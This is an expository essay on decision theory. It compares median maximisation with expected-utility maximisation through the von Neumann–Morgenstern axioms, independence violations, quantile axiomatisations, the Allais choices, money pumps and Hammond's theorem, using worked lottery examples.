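# Maximising the median versus maximising expected utility: when another objective is equivalent to a utility function

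## What do a median maximiser and an expected-utility maximiser each rank?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Under the standard rule, the agent gives every possible outcome a number, called a utility, and picks the option with the highest utility on average. Under a rival rule, it picks the option with the best median, or middle, result, however far the other results lie above or below it. The two rules often agree, but sometimes they pick different options. Whether someone who follows the median rule is still maximising the expectation of some utility function is disputed, and part of the dispute is about what "utility" means.

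A median maximiser and an expected-utility maximiser both rank lotteries. A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, so a career or a medical treatment counts as well as a raffle ticket. An *outcome* is a complete description of how things turn out, as far as the agent cares about it. A *policy* is a full plan that specifies an action for every situation that may arise, such as "carry an umbrella if the forecast mentions rain, otherwise leave it at home", so each policy yields one lottery. The *menu* is the set of policies or lotteries available in a decision problem. An *objective* is any rule that gives each lottery a number, so that the agent can choose the lottery with the highest number. Both maximisers use objectives in this sense.

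The *median* of a lottery is the largest value m such that the outcome is at least m with probability one half or more. *Expected utility* is the probability-weighted average of a utility function u over outcomes. If a lottery yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). When u(x) = x, this is the mean. The table compares three lotteries over sums of money.

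| Lottery | What it pays | Median | Mean | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 for certain | 49 | 49 | 7 |
| Likely | 64 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 64 | 38.4 | 4.8 |
| Long shot | 900 with probability 0.1, otherwise 9 | 9 | 98.1 | 5.7 |

Likely has a median of 64 because the chance of getting at least 64 is 0.6, which is more than one half. Long shot has a median of 9 because the chance of getting 900 is only 0.1. A median maximiser therefore ranks Likely above Safe and Safe above Long shot, while an agent that maximises the mean ranks them in the reverse order. An agent that values each extra coin less than the one before might instead maximise the average square root of the money, which puts Safe first. Expected utility is therefore a family of objectives, one for each utility function, and their rankings here differ from each other and from the median's.

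### The axioms and what they deliver

Averaging something other than money is an old idea. Machina (2008), in *Expected Utility Hypothesis*, traces it to the mathematicians Gabriel Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, who wanted to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play the St Petersburg game. That game offers a 1/2 chance of 1 dollar, a 1/4 chance of 2 dollars, a 1/8 chance of 4 dollars and so on. Every term adds 50 cents to the mean, so the mean is infinite. Cramer and Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm or the square root of wealth, which makes the game worth a moderate sum. (Its median is 2 dollars.)

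Their proposal did not explain why an agent should average utilities. In their 1944 book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that an agent whose preferences between lotteries satisfy certain conditions must behave as if it were averaging a utility function. The result is now usually stated with four conditions. To "mix" lottery A with lottery C means to play A with some fixed probability and C otherwise.

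- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if A is preferred to B, then A mixed with any C is preferred to B mixed with C in the same proportion.

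Independence is the most important of the axioms behind expected utility. Machina gives the usual argument for it using a coin toss. The agent gets C if the coin lands tails, and must choose before the toss whether to get A or B if it lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the choice makes no difference. If it lands heads, the agent is simply choosing between A and B, and ought to have the same preference between them as it would without the coin.

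The proof of the theorem is short enough to work through with the outcomes in the table. Suppose an agent satisfies the axioms and prefers more money to less. We assign a utility of 0 to the worst outcome, 0, and a utility of 1 to the best, 900. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between 49 for certain and some gamble that pays either 900 or 0. The chance of winning 900 in that gamble is the utility of 49. Suppose this chance is 7/30, and that the same test gives 8/30 for 64 and 3/30 for 9.

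By independence, the agent is indifferent to replacing any intermediate sum in a lottery with the equivalent gamble between 900 and 0. After these replacements, Safe gives a 7/30 chance of 900, or about 0.233. Likely gives a chance of 0.6 × 8/30 = 0.16, and Long shot gives a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 3/30 = 0.19. All three are now gambles between the same two prizes, and independence implies that the agent prefers a larger chance of the better prize. The agent therefore ranks Safe first, Long shot second and Likely last. Each lottery's chance of 900 is its expected utility.

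Those utilities are the square roots from the table divided by 30, and the division did not change the ranking. In general, the theorem fixes the utility function only up to scale and zero point. U and aU + b describe the same agent whenever a is positive, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Any other change to the function describes an agent with different preferences between some lotteries.

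The theorem also implies that once the agent's trade-offs have fixed the five utilities, those utilities determine every comparison between lotteries over the five outcomes. This is a stronger result than that some function fits some choice, because the utilities stay the same when options are added to the menu or withdrawn.

A median maximiser satisfies completeness and transitivity because it ranks options by a number. It fails continuity, which the first step of the proof requires. A mixture of 900 and 0 has a median of 900 if the chance of 900 is at least one half, and a median of 0 otherwise. No mixture is exactly as good as a certain 49, so the proof cannot assign 49 a utility. The median rule also violates independence.

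### Where the median rule comes from

In economics, the proposal goes back to Manski (1986), *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. Manski asked whether there are interesting rules for choice under uncertainty that use only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between them. One such rule is to maximise a fixed quantile of the distribution of utility, such as the median. (The quantile at level 0.1 marks off the worst tenth of the probability, and the median is the quantile at level 0.5.) Another is to maximise the probability of an outcome above a fixed critical level. Manski (1988) published the work under the same title in *Theory and Decision*.

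Ranking by the median needs only an order on the outcomes, because applying a strictly increasing function to their values doesn't change which outcome is in the middle. If the function is the square root, the new median is the square root of the old one. The medians in the table change from 49, 64 and 9 to 7, 8 and 3, and Likely still wins. Under averaging, the same change moved the winner from Long shot to Safe.

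Manski did not present quantile rules as superior to expected utility, and he gave no axioms for them. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, supplied five axioms that an agent's choices satisfy exactly when the agent maximises some quantile. At level 0 the agent judges options only by their worst possible result, at level 1 only by their best, and at level 0.5 by their median. Her motivating cases include careers and letter grades, where people can say which of two results is better but have no natural measure of how much better. Averaging such results requires making up numbers for them, and the recommendation may depend on which numbers are chosen.

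Manski and Rostek resolve exact ties downwards, so a fair coin paying 100 or nothing has a median of 0 under their definition and 100 under the one used here. The two definitions can differ only where the probability splits at exactly one half.

In 2015 a different worry led members of LessWrong, an online discussion forum, to the idea. They were debating Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for a small payment. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward grows faster than its probability shrinks, an agent that maximises average utility will pay. In March a member writing as Houshalter suggested using the median instead. In September Stuart Armstrong (2015) worked out a version of the proposal in *Median utility rather than mean?*, and Houshalter (2015) then defended it at greater length in *Against Expected Utility*.

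Both apply the median to whole policies. Armstrong describes a single "ultra-choice" in which the agent lists every policy it could follow, computes the median result of each, and adopts the best. An example from the March discussion shows why this matters. Two bets depend on the same roll of a die. One loses 5 dollars on a 1 or 2 and wins 1 dollar otherwise; the other loses 5 dollars on a 5 or 6 and wins 1 dollar otherwise. Each bet alone has a median of plus 1, but together they lose 4 dollars on four of the six faces, so the median of the pair is minus 4. The mean of the pair is minus 2, the sum of the two bets' means of minus 1 each. Because medians don't add across bets as means do, an agent that wants the best median has to look at the lottery its whole plan produces.

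### Two meanings of "utility"

In much of the 2015 argument, Vaniver and Houshalter were using "utility" in two different, established senses. Vaniver (2015), in comments on *Open thread, Mar. 2*, answered the suggestion by saying that utility is "defined as the thing that you maximize the expected value of". Houshalter replied that utility is a way of ordering and comparing outcomes by how desirable they are, and that averaging is a separate matter.

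Houshalter starts with a measure of how good outcomes are, such as the number of lives saved, which is fixed before considering risk. Taking the mean and taking the median are two ways to apply that measure when the outcome is uncertain. *Against Expected Utility* therefore gives an agent two functions, one that scores outcomes and one that scores probability distributions over those scores.

Vaniver meant the function that the theorem constructs from choices between lotteries. Saying that 49 has utility 7/30 therefore means only that the agent would swap 49 for a 7/30 chance of 900. In Vaniver's example, three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Saying that a new outcome has utility 4 implies that the agent would be indifferent between the outcome worth 2 and a coin toss between the new outcome and the one worth 0.

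Economists were confused about the same thing sixty years earlier. According to Machina, many readers thought von Neumann and Morgenstern had overturned the prevailing view that preferences among sure things have an order but no magnitude. The confusion lasted until writers such as Daniel Ellsberg in 1954 and William Baumol in 1958 distinguished the utility that ranks lotteries from the utility that ranks sure things.

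"Take the median of utility" makes sense if utility is a measure fixed in advance, but not if it is the function constructed from an agent's choices. If the agent satisfies the axioms, its choices determine its utilities, and the median rule can then contradict those choices. For example, the agent above, whose utilities were the square roots over 30, has median utilities of 7/30 for Safe, 8/30 for Likely and 3/30 for Long shot. The median rule would choose Likely, which the agent ranks last. An agent that ranks lotteries by their medians violates the axioms, so the theorem constructs no utility function for it, and there is no median utility to take.

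A median maximiser uses only the order in which a measure ranks outcomes, even when that measure is fixed in advance. Houshalter argued that the median rule lets an agent value ever larger numbers of lives without limit and still refuse Pascal's mugger. A commenter on *Against Expected Utility* pointed out that "without limit" has no meaning here, because any increasing rescaling of the measure leaves a median maximiser's choices unchanged. The same agent therefore fits a bounded scale and an unbounded one equally well.

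Houshalter's case against averaging has the same ambiguity. He describes expected utility as the best policy when the number of bets approaches infinity, because luck then cancels out, and objects that real agents make finitely many bets. That is a fair objection to averaging lives saved merely because averaging works well in the long run. But it doesn't apply to the theorem, which, as Vaniver replied, holds for a single bet. Anyone who rejects the theorem's conclusion must reject one of its axioms, and when a commenter asked Houshalter which one he rejected, he named independence.

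Clarifying the word does not end the disagreement. Another participant in the March discussion had argued to Houshalter that any decision rule either behaves badly on some finite collection of bets or amounts to maximising the expected value of some utility function, perhaps not the one its user had in mind. Houshalter denied that the median rule does either. He wrote that no assignment of utilities would make an expected-utility maximiser do the same thing, and he repeated the claim in *Against Expected Utility*. Armstrong, who was also defending the median, granted in the comments on his own post that choosing a median-maximising policy violates independence, but added that there is "almost certainly" a utility function whose maximisation is equivalent to following that policy. Others go further and hold that every policy maximises some utility function. These claims can be compatible if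 the utility function is allowed to depend on the policy it describes.

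## Why does ranking by the median violate independence?

Houshalter claimed that no assignment of utilities would make an expected-utility maximiser choose as a median maximiser does. He was right if he meant that the two can't make the same choice from every set of options, and two lotteries are enough to prove it. Lottery A pays 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. Lottery B pays 5 for certain. A's median is 10 and B's is 5, so a median maximiser prefers A.

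Now we mix each lottery with a sure 0, keeping a weight of 0.6 on the original lottery. The chance of getting 10 from A falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and B becomes a 0.6 chance of 5.

| Lottery | What it pays | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 10 |
| B | 5 for certain | 5 |
| A mixed with a sure 0 | 10 with probability 0.36, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| B mixed with a sure 0 | 5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 5 |

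Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion reverses the preference, which independence rules out. None of the probabilities is exactly one half, so the reversal does not depend on how one breaks ties.

Ranking by the median violates independence because the median depends on the distribution at a single point. *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (Bellini and Peri, 2021) calls this property "locality". Moving probability among outcomes above the median, or among outcomes below it, doesn't change the median. For example, A's median would still be 10 if its losing prize were a debt of 1,000 instead of 0.

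Mixing a lottery with a sure 0 adds probability at the bottom, so the median of the mixture corresponds to a different point in the original lottery. The mixture reaches any level above 0 with 0.6 times the original probability, so its median reaches that level only if the original probability is at least 0.5/0.6, or 5/6. The median maximiser, who first compared A and B by what each gives with probability one half, now compares them by what each gives with probability 5/6. B gives 5 with certainty. A gives 10 with probability 0.6, which is above one half but below 5/6, so the maximiser prefers A to B but prefers the mixture containing B to the one containing A.

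The agent's preference between the mixtures depends on the weight given to the original lotteries. A's mixture keeps its median of 10 as long as the weight on A is at least 5/6. For weights from 1/2 up to 5/6, the agent prefers B's mixture. Below 1/2, both mixtures have a median of 0 and the agent is indifferent. Mixing with something good can also reverse a preference. A lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0 has a median of 0, so the agent prefers B. If both are mixed with a sure 20, again with weight 0.6 on the originals, the first lottery's mixture has a 0.24 + 0.4 = 0.64 chance of paying at least 10. Its median is now 10, while B's mixture still has a median of 5.

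### No utility function fits both choices

Suppose some utility function u did reproduce the preference for A over B. Then

0.6u(10) + 0.4u(0) > u(5).

Multiply both sides by 0.6 and add 0.4u(0):

0.36u(10) + 0.64u(0) > 0.6u(5) + 0.4u(0).

The left side is now the expected utility of A's mixture, and the right side is that of B's. An expected-utility maximiser that prefers A to B must therefore prefer A's mixture to B's, but the median maximiser prefers B's mixture. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of u, not even that more money is better.

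No utility function fits both of the median maximiser's choices. If we set u(0) = 0 and u(10) = 1, only u(5) remains open. A has higher expected utility than B exactly when u(5) is below 0.6. A's mixture has higher expected utility than B's exactly when 0.36 is more than 0.6u(5), which again means that u(5) is below 0.6. The median maximiser chooses A over B but B's mixture over A's, so u(5) would have to be both below and above 0.6.

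Continuity fails here as it did for 900 and 0, because mixtures of a sure 10 and a sure 0 jump from a median of 0 to a median of 10 and never match a sure 5. Averaging the two middle values when the probability splits evenly doesn't restore continuity. It gives the even mixture a median of 5, but MacIver (2013) answers this on his blog by moving the middle outcome off centre. Mixtures of 1 and 5 then have medians of 1, 3 or 5, and none of them matches a sure 2.

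A median maximiser can still put a price on every lottery, since each is exactly as good as its own median paid for certain.

### Linearity in the probabilities

The algebra above worked because expected utility is, in Machina's phrase, "linear in the probabilities". It multiplies the probability of each outcome by a fixed number and adds up the products. If V is such a function, the value of a mixture with weight w on A and the rest on C is

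wV(A) + (1 − w)V(C).

Replacing A with B changes the mixture's value by w(V(B) − V(A)). The term for C cancels, whatever C is, so the mixtures rank in the same order as A and B.

Conversely, by the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an objective obeys independence only if it ranks lotteries as some linear function would. The objective itself need not be linear. Machina points out that the cube of expected utility represents the same preferences as expected utility, because cubing preserves order. The theorem also assumes continuity. Without that assumption, the only additional rankings over finitely many outcomes are lexicographic ones, which compare expected utilities and break ties with a second utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists such rankings among the ways of handling infinite value. They cannot be represented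 by a single number per lottery, so they are not objectives in the sense used here.

Machina draws lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle. Here the corners are the outcomes 0, 5 and 10, and a lottery lies nearer to a corner the more probable that outcome is. Lotteries that an expected-utility maximiser finds equally good lie on the same straight line, and these lines are parallel. Mixing lotteries with a sure 0 in the same proportion moves each one the same fraction of the way to the 0 corner. The segment from A to B shrinks but keeps its direction, so A's mixture lies on a better line than B's whenever A lies on a better line than B.

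For a median maximiser, the triangle splits into three regions. Every lottery near the 10 corner, where the chance of 10 is at least one half, has a median of 10. Every lottery near the 0 corner, where the chance of 0 is more than one half, has a median of 0. The median is 5 everywhere else. Moving both lotteries 40 per cent of the way to the 0 corner takes A from the region for 10 to the region for 0, while B stays in the region for 5.

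Each region is convex, so the median rule satisfies one consequence of independence. Mixing two lotteries with equal medians gives a lottery with that same median, as Bellini and Peri show for quantiles in general. But the rule can violate independence when the agent mixes each of two lotteries with the same third lottery.

The mean minus the standard deviation, a common way of penalising risk, doesn't satisfy even that. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. A lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0 has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, so it scores 4, the same as a certain payment of 4. An even mixture of the two has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of about 3.5, so it scores about 2.5.

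The rule reverses preferences too. The same lottery scores 4 and a sure 3 scores 3, so the rule prefers the lottery. If each is mixed evenly with a sure 0, the lottery becomes a 0.4 chance of 10, with a mean of 4, a standard deviation of about 4.9 and a score of about −0.9. The sure 3 becomes an even chance of 3 or 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 1.5 and a score of 0. The preference reverses because the mean is linear in the probabilities, but the standard deviation depends on the square of the mean, which multiplies probabilities together. The rule also prefers a sure 0, which scores 0, to a 0.4 chance of 10. A median maximiser might be indifferent between those two, but it would never prefer the sure 0, which is no better at any quantile.

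### Mixing two lotteries is not holding both

Independence concerns mixtures of lotteries, which are easy to confuse with sums. A mixture of A and C gives the agent only one of the two lotteries, while their sum gives it the payments from both. Adding a sure 0 to A leaves A unchanged, but mixing A with a sure 0 changed the median from 10 to 0.

Independence concerns only mixtures of lotteries, so an agent can satisfy it and still value two lotteries together differently from the sum of their separate values. For example, an agent that maximises the expected square root of money satisfies independence, because it maximises expected utility. If a fair coin pays 100 or nothing, the expected square root is 5, so the agent values the coin at a sure 25. Two separate coins pay 200 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/2 and nothing with probability 1/4. Their expected square root is about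 8.54, so together they are worth about 73, much more than twice 25. The fact that medians do not add across bets, as with the two bets on one die, is therefore not by itself evidence that the median rule violates independence.

The independence axiom is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two options not change when a third becomes available. The median rule satisfies this second condition because each lottery's median depends only on that lottery. Adding a third lottery to a menu that contains A and B leaves their medians at 10 and 5.

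The coin-toss argument for independence also assumes, as Machina does, that the agent treats a toss followed by a lottery exactly like the one-stage lottery with the same overall chances. We used this assumption to calculate the 0.36 chance of 10 in A's mixture. An agent that learns the result of the toss before choosing faces a different decision problem.

### What the median rule obeys instead

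Although the median rule violates independence, its ranking stays the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of the outcomes, because the median is rescaled in the same way, as the earlier example with square roots showed. A ranking by expected utility can change under such a rescaling.

Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, calls this property ordinal covariance and characterises quantiles by three axioms:

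- *Ordinal covariance*: rescaling the outcomes by a continuous, strictly increasing function rescales the value of the lottery in the same way.
- *Monotonicity*: if one lottery stochastically dominates another, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level and a higher chance for some level, its value is at least as high.
- *Semicontinuity*: when lotteries approach a limit, the value may jump at the limit in one direction only.

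The median is semicontinuous but not continuous. Consider a mixture of 10 and 0 in which the chance of 10 rises towards one half. The median stays at 0, then jumps to 10 when the chance reaches one half if ties resolve upwards, or once it exceeds one half if they resolve downwards. Chambers states the axiom as upper semicontinuity. *One axiom to rule them all* (Fadina, Liu and Wang, 2022) restates his theorem for quantiles that resolve ties downwards and uses lower semicontinuity. Bellini and Peri's results match upper semicontinuity to resolving ties upwards and lower semicontinuity to resolving them downwards.

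Ordinal covariance is a demanding axiom, as a step in the proof by Fadina and colleagues shows. Suppose an objective gives A its mean value, 6, and we rescale the outcomes so that 0 and 10 stay fixed but 6 becomes 7. Since A pays only 0 or 10, it is still the same lottery and must still have the value 6. But ordinal covariance requires its value to be 7, which is a contradiction. The value of A therefore cannot lie between its outcomes and must be 0 or 10. It switches from 0 to 10 when the 10 becomes probable enough, and each quantile sets a different threshold for the switch.

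Their own theorem needs only one axiom. If the objective commutes with every continuous rescaling that never reverses the order of two outcomes, including rescalings that merge outcomes, then it is a quantile, and monotonicity and semicontinuity follow. They also show that, on distributions without gaps, the median is the only objective that commutes with order-reversing functions as well, such as the one that turns every gain into an equal loss. Gaps break this symmetry because of ties. Under the upward convention, a fair coin that pays 100 or 0 has a median of 100, but reversing the sign of its payoffs gives a median of 0, not −100.

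Every quantile violates independence, not only the median. An agent that ranks by any quantile below the maximum prefers a sure 10 to a sure 5, but is indifferent once both are mixed with a large enough chance of 0. An agent that ranks by the best possible result becomes indifferent once both are mixed with any chance of 20. Given the theorems above, an agent that wants its valuations to use only the order of outcomes, in Chambers's sense, has to give up independence.

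Rostek's axioms describe the same kind of agent without assuming that it starts with probabilities. Her options assign outcomes to possible states of the world, and an event is a set of states. On a ten-sided die, for example, A might pay 10 on rolls of 1 to 6 and 0 on the rest. Her five axioms are, in plain words:

- *Ordering*: the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of the options.
- *Pivotal monotonicity*: every option has a "pivotal" event on which it yields a single outcome. Replacing that outcome with a better one never makes the option worse. Changing the outcomes elsewhere makes no difference, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it.
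- *Comparative probability*: suppose the agent would rather have the better of two prizes on event E and the worse on event F than the other way round. Changing what happens outside E and F never makes it strictly prefer the opposite arrangement.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the agent is not indifferent between all options.
- *Event continuity*: for options with two possible outcomes, one can divide the states into pieces so small that changing the outcome on any one piece does not overturn a strict preference.

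For a median maximiser, A's pivotal event is a roll of 1 to 6. Under pivotal monotonicity, the outcomes on the other four rolls can change without affecting A's ranking, as long as they stay below 10. This is locality in another form.

Leonard Savage's version of expected utility, which also derives probabilities from choices, has a stronger condition called the sure-thing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this means that if two options agree outside an event, the preference between them should depend only on what happens within the event. An example based on Rostek's shows how the median rule violates this principle. A median maximiser is indifferent between winning a prize with probability 0.3 and winning it with probability 0.2, because the median of both bets is the losing outcome. If both bets also pay on a further event with probability 0.25, the chances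 of winning rise to 0.55 and 0.45. The agent then strictly prefers the first bet, because its median is now the prize. Rostek uses this effect to infer the agent's probabilities from its choices.

Under comparative probability, such a change can create or remove a preference between two bets on the same prizes, but it can't reverse one. A and B offer different prizes and neither dominates the other, so a full reversal is possible.

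### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence is a set of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the usual version, an urn holds 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of dollars. The agent chooses between P and Q, and separately between R and S.

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
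| R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many people choose P over Q, and S over R. P and Q pay the same as each other on balls 12 to 100, and so do R and S. On balls 1 to 11, P pays the same as R, and Q pays the same as S, so by the sure-thing principle anyone who prefers P to Q should prefer R to S. No utility function fits both common choices, because with u(0) = 0, preferring P to Q requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5), and preferring S to R requires the reverse inequality.

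A median maximiser doesn't show this pattern, because it is indifferent between P and Q, which both have a median of 1 million, and between R and S, which both have a median of 0. An expected-utility maximiser would also be indifferent in both cases if 5 million had exactly 1.1 times the utility of 1 million, so we could not distinguish the two agents from these two choices alone.

The median maximiser still violates independence here. Suppose the urn holds only balls 1 to 11. The agent then chooses between a sure 1 million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million, and it strictly prefers the gamble. Adding the other 89 balls makes it indifferent, whether they all pay 1 million or all pay nothing. Machina reports growing evidence that people's preferences depart systematically from linearity in the probabilities, and the Allais choices are part of that evidence. But those choices don't support the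 idea that people maximise medians, because a median maximiser would be indifferent between P and Q and between R and S.

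## What happens when a median maximiser decides one step at a time?

A median maximiser prefers A to B, but prefers a mixture of B and a sure 0 to the same mixture of A and a sure 0. If the agent only ever made one choice, these preferences would merely be odd. They become a practical problem when the agent chooses after a chance event.

Suppose someone rolls a ten-sided die. On a roll of 7 to 10, which has probability 0.4, the agent gets 0 and the game ends. On a roll of 1 to 6, the agent chooses between A, which gives 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, and B, which gives 5 for certain.

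| Plan | Lottery before the roll | Median before the roll | Median after a good roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 10 with probability 0.36, otherwise 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Take B | 5 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 5 | 5 |

Before the roll, the best plan is to take B if the agent gets to choose. After a good roll, the agent does get to choose, but it now prefers A, even though it has learned nothing new about A or B.

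An expected-utility maximiser never ends up in this position, because it satisfies independence. For example, an agent that maximises the mean compares 3.6 with 3 before the roll and 6 with 5 afterwards, and prefers A both times.

A median maximiser that foresees its change of mind would pay to prevent it. If it expects to take A, its overall median is 0. Paying a fee of 1 before the roll to lock in B would leave it with 4 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, a median of 4. It would pay any fee below 5. Even at 4.99, when it gains 0.01 with probability 0.6 and loses 4.99 with probability 0.4, it prefers to commit. But after a good roll, it would pay any fee below 5 to be released from the commitment.

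The same agent would give up almost 5 to avoid learning the result of the roll before it chooses. Suppose it can choose between A and B either before the roll or after hearing the result. If it hears the result first, it will take A, so it prefers to choose before the roll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the rejection of free information among the standard worries about theories that drop the independence axiom.

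### Two money pumps

In a *money pump*, a trader gets an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew in advance which offers were coming. The agent's preferences alone cause the loss, since the trader needs no better information than the agent has.

The simplest pump works on a *naive* agent, which adopts whatever plan looks best now, assumes it will carry the plan out, and then reconsiders at the next step. Suppose the agent holds a ticket that gives it A after a good roll. Before the roll, a trader offers to swap this for a ticket that gives it B instead, for a price of 1. The swap raises the agent's median from 0 to 4, so it accepts. After a good roll, the trader offers to change B back into A for another 1. The agent can keep a certain 4 or take a 0.6 chance of 8 and a 0.4 chance of −2. The gamble has a median of 8, so the agent accepts again. It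 now has A, which its original ticket would have given it, but it is 2 poorer. After a bad roll, it is 1 poorer because it paid for the first swap.

An agent that looks ahead avoids this. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, illustrates the method with an agent whose preferences run in a circle, from A to B to C and back to A. If the agent treats each offer as the only decision it will ever face, it pays a penny for each of three swaps and ends up with what it started with. A *sophisticated* agent uses backward induction. It works out what it would do at the last step, takes that as given when deciding the step before, and continues back to the first step. It then stops after one swap, with something it prefers to what it had. A sophisticated median maximiser likewise refuses the trader's first offer, because it sees that the two trades together would lower its median from 0 to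 −1.

But looking ahead doesn't protect it from a trader who rearranges the offers. *Risk* gives a second sequence in which the agent with circular preferences pays a penny at the start because of what it foresees. That sequence would fail against a median maximiser, whose preferences are transitive, but a different one exploits its violation of independence. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a pump of this design in a 2022 book defending money-pump arguments.

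The agent now starts with the ticket for B. The trader says that after a good roll she will offer to exchange B for A for free. If the agent pays her 1 before the roll, she will not make the offer. Refusing both offers would leave the agent with 5 after a good roll and 0 after a bad one. A sophisticated median maximiser pays, because it knows that it would otherwise accept the exchange, which would lower its overall median to 0.

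| Agent | What it does | After a bad roll | After a good roll | Overall median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Refuses to pay, then takes A | 0 | 10 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Pays 1 and keeps B | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Resolute | Refuses to pay and keeps B | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The sophisticated agent ends up 1 worse off, whatever the roll, than if it had simply refused both offers. The last agent in the table does refuse both. *Resolute choice*, which the philosopher Edward McClennen developed in a 1990 book on dynamic choice, means choosing the best whole plan at the start and keeping to it, whatever one would prefer on looking afresh later. (The naive agent does badly by its own lights, with a median of 0, but the trader makes no money from it here.)

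*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post that urges readers to give up independence, originally described sophisticated choosers as immune to money pumps because they never form a plan that they will later abandon. Elliott Thornley objected in the comments that they can be pumped on the usual definition. The post's author agreed in an added note and concluded that only resolute choice gives full protection. The table supports Thornley's objection. The original claim holds only for pumps that depend on the agent failing to predict its own choices, like the first one here.

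Some violations of independence are harder to exploit. With the Allais urn, mixing only turned the median maximiser's strict preference into indifference. To exploit such an agent, Gustafsson assumes that if any prize in a lottery is improved, the agent strictly prefers the improved lottery to the original. A median maximiser doesn't satisfy this assumption, since it doesn't value A more if the losing prize rises from 0 to 1. The pump with B's ticket doesn't need the assumption, because the agent's preference there reverses.

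The argument also does not depend on whether such traders exist, because, according to *Risk*, it is not really about money. Preferences of this kind can lead an agent to a plan that is worse than another available plan in every case, even if nobody profits from the mistake.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of reasoning into a general theorem. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, considered decision trees in which the agent makes some moves, chance makes others, and every path ends in a consequence. He asked about rules that pick out one or more acceptable options at every choice point of every tree, and imposed three conditions on them:

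- *Consequentialism*: if two trees put the same consequences within reach, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however different their shapes.
- *Consistency*: at any choice point, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every finite tree with consequences from the given set.

Any rule that meets these conditions ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies independence. If acceptable choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the rule maximises expected utility.

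The choice between A and B shows how the proof works. If a rule picks A when A and B are the only options, consistency requires it to pick A after a good roll of the die too, so in our tree it ends up with a 0.36 chance of 10. In a second tree, there is no roll beforehand, and the agent chooses directly between a 0.36 chance of 10 and a 0.6 chance of 5. Both trees offer the same two lotteries, so by consequentialism the rule must pick the 0.36 chance of 10 here too, which is what independence requires. A median maximiser picks the 0.6 chance of 5 in the second tree, so it must break one of the conditions. The median rule also violates continuity, but this argument doesn't use continuity.

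Naive and sophisticated median maximisers satisfy Hammond's consistency, since they treat what remains of the tree as a separate problem. They violate consequentialism, because the lottery they get depends on the shape of the tree. They get A's mixture in our tree and B's in the second tree. A resolute agent gets B's mixture in both trees, so it satisfies consequentialism. It violates consistency, because it takes B after a good roll but would take A if the choice between A and B were the whole problem.

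These labels have caused some confusion because others use the same words differently. In *On The Independence Axiom*, "dynamic consistency" means following through on the plan made at the start, and "consequentialism" means considering only what is still possible. Under these definitions, the two together imply independence. The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency and the resolute agent gives up consequentialism, which nearly reverses the earlier labels. Under either set of labels, no median maximiser can both carry out the plan with the best overall median and consider only what is still possible at each choice.

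The post's author concludes that independence is sufficient for avoiding money pumps but not necessary, and the resolute agent in the table proves this. The conclusion is easy to overstate. As one commenter pointed out, agents that satisfy independence also stick to their plans, so being resolute doesn't indicate that an agent violates the axiom. Several commenters made a similar complaint about the post's main example, an agent that maximises the long-run growth rate of its wealth.

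### Taking the median of medians

One could also try to remove the conflict by changing how the agent evaluates its plans at the start. The economists Luciano de Castro and Antonio Galvao took this approach in a 2019 model of choice over time. Their agent works backwards through the tree instead of computing the median of the final lottery. It replaces each later stage with a single value, then takes the median of those values at the stage before.

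In our tree, the agent begins with the choice after a good roll. A has a median of 10 and B has a median of 5, so it will take A, and it values the choice at 10. Before the roll, it has a 0.6 chance of something worth 10 and a 0.4 chance of 0, which gives a median of 10. The agent plans to take A and still wants A after the roll, so it never wants to commit itself in advance. De Castro and Galvao prove that their agents are dynamically consistent in general.

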